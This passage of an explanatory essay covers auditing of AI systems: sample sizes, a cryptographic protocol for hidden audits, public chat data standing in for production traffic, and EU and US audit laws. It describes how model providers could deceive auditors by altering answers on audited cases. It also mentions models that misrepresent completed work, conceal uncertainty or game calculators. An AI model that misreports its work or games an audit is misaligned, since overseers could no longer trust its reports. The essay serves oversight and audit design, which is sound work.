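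The auditor should keep the dates of live checks, such as visits or interviews, secret. The audit also needs a minimum sample size, because a developer could hide an exaggeration inside the wide margin of error of a small sample. Suppose the developer reports 98.5% when the true rate is 97%. With 1,000 graded conversations, the margin around 98.5% is about 0.8 points, so an auditor who knew the true rate would notice the gap. With 100, the margin is about 2.4 points, and the developer could blame chance. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that hid exaggerations this way and found that a minimum sample size exposed it at the first audit. They also expect, but did not test, that undisclosed audit dates would make it harder for a company to report accurately during audits and misreport between them.

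### Hiding which answers the auditor will check

Auditors may also want to test a system with their own questions instead of reading old conversations. The provider could then give them better answers than it gives customers, much as Meta cleaned up the results of ad searches it knew regulators would run. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few answers a provider would need to change to deceive an auditor. In one example, an auditor uses 200 cases from each of two groups to test whether a system that makes yes-or-no decisions treats the groups equally. The provider can hide a one-percentage-point difference between them by changing two answers.

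Their protocol, published in August 2026, hides the audited cases in a larger set. The auditor and the provider first agree on the larger set. The provider then answers every case in it and commits to the answers with a fingerprint. Finally, the auditor retrieves the answers to a random subset without revealing which cases it chose.

An auditor can use private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, to look up an entry in a provider's database without revealing which entry it wants. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the position it wants and zeros elsewhere. The provider combines the encrypted list with its whole table of answers, without decrypting the list, and returns a result from which the auditor can recover the answer. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, a lookup in a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

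The auditor also includes some cases for which it already knows the system's normal answer, perhaps because it asked as an ordinary customer. If the provider has changed one of these answers, the auditor will notice. For *k* such cases, the earlier formula gives the chance of detection, with *k* replacing *n* and the share of changed answers replacing *f*.

Godinot and colleagues calculated that hiding the audited cases roughly doubled the chance of detecting a cheating provider in most of the seven combinations of dataset and protected group they examined. On data about criminal defendants divided by race, 50 known answers raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. On a set of social media posts divided by language, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The smaller language group made up just 8% of those posts, so the provider could change the result with very few false answers.

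The doubling depends partly on the set-up. In the ordinary audit, the provider hid half of the unfairness, which was just enough to pass. When it didn't know which cases would be audited, it had to allow for an unlucky draw. The reported numbers of changes correspond to hiding all of the unfairness, which meant changing about twice the share of answers. A provider willing to accept roughly an even chance of failing could change the same share as before and would be no easier to catch. The protocol makes cheating riskier but does not guarantee that an auditor will detect it.

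Godinot and colleagues describe the protocol as a proof of concept. The provider still knows the large set and could improve its answers to all of it while treating real customers differently. The set also has to resemble real use, or a good result will be weak evidence about other cases. They tested the method on simple yes-or-no classifiers, not on chat models, whose long answers someone still has to grade.

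Once a developer has committed to its log of stored conversations, it cannot change the records an auditor draws without creating a mismatch between the log and its fingerprint, even if it knows which records were drawn. Hidden retrieval would be more useful when the auditor wants to keep its known answers secret for another audit.

### Private conversations and a public substitute

An outside auditor may not be allowed to read the conversations. People tell AI assistants about their health, work and relationships, and developers promise to protect this information. A random audit limits the intrusion because the auditor reads only the sampled records, for example 300 of them. The auditor could read them on the developer's premises, after software has removed names and addresses, and take away only the grades. But some people could still be recognisable from what they wrote, and a business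 customer's contract may forbid even this.

Public conversations are a possible substitute. WildChat, which Sheahan and Carroll used to test recent OpenAI models, contains a million conversations from people who received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published. Each recent model wrote a new version of the last reply, and another model graded the new replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour.

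Predictions for three of the models were off by about a factor of three on average. Individual errors could be larger, but 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. The method also detected calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking, at a rate similar to that in real use.

A threefold error is acceptable for telling whether a problem is rare or common, but it is too large for checking a conformance figure. If the true violation rate is 3%, an estimate within a factor of three could be from 1% to 9%, which puts conformance between 91% and 99%. An outsider could not use such an estimate to dispute a claim of 98%.

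The errors were far larger for behaviours tied to agent tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work or promising to work in the background. This is unsurprising because the conversations are old and mostly short. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also lack some of the evidence OpenAI has. OpenAI's grader could normally read the model's private reasoning, which helps show whether a model is concealing something. When the grader couldn't see that reasoning, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

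Public data may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the answers of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, an automated auditing tool developed by Anthropic, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll caution that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and that both methods may mainly measure common faults instead of rare, serious ones.

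The comparison with production traffic also required OpenAI's private data, so outsiders could not have established the threefold error. OpenAI or another developer would have to repeat the comparison as models and their uses change. Because WildChat is public, a developer could also train a model on it, and the model might then behave better on those conversations than on new ones. Newer public collections that include agent tasks would help, and Sheahan and Carroll call on developers to check such collections against their private traffic.

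### What laws and bills require

European law already requires some monitoring and auditing. Burnat and Davidson explain that Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring throughout a high-risk system's lifetime, but the provider does the monitoring, not an outside auditor.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to the relevant data and premises. But the platforms choose and pay their auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The law sets conditions for the auditors' independence but does not assign auditors at random.

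Burnat and Davidson note that these European rules are often clearer about how frequently companies must report than about how to build a sample that others can verify. The rules do not set a minimum sample size. A minimum could penalise services with few users, and companies could challenge any particular number in court.

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with several colleagues. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, depending on the developer's size. The bill's stated focus is catastrophic risk, so its audits would not necessarily check everyday conformance figures.

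OpenAI supports the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. But in mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance organisation Fathom, praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could make audits cheaper and attract more expertise. But auditors also competed under Gujarat's old system, and they won business by charging little and reporting what the factories wanted. AI verifiers would have more reason to compete on accuracy if the developer could not choose them and someone else regularly repeated their checks.
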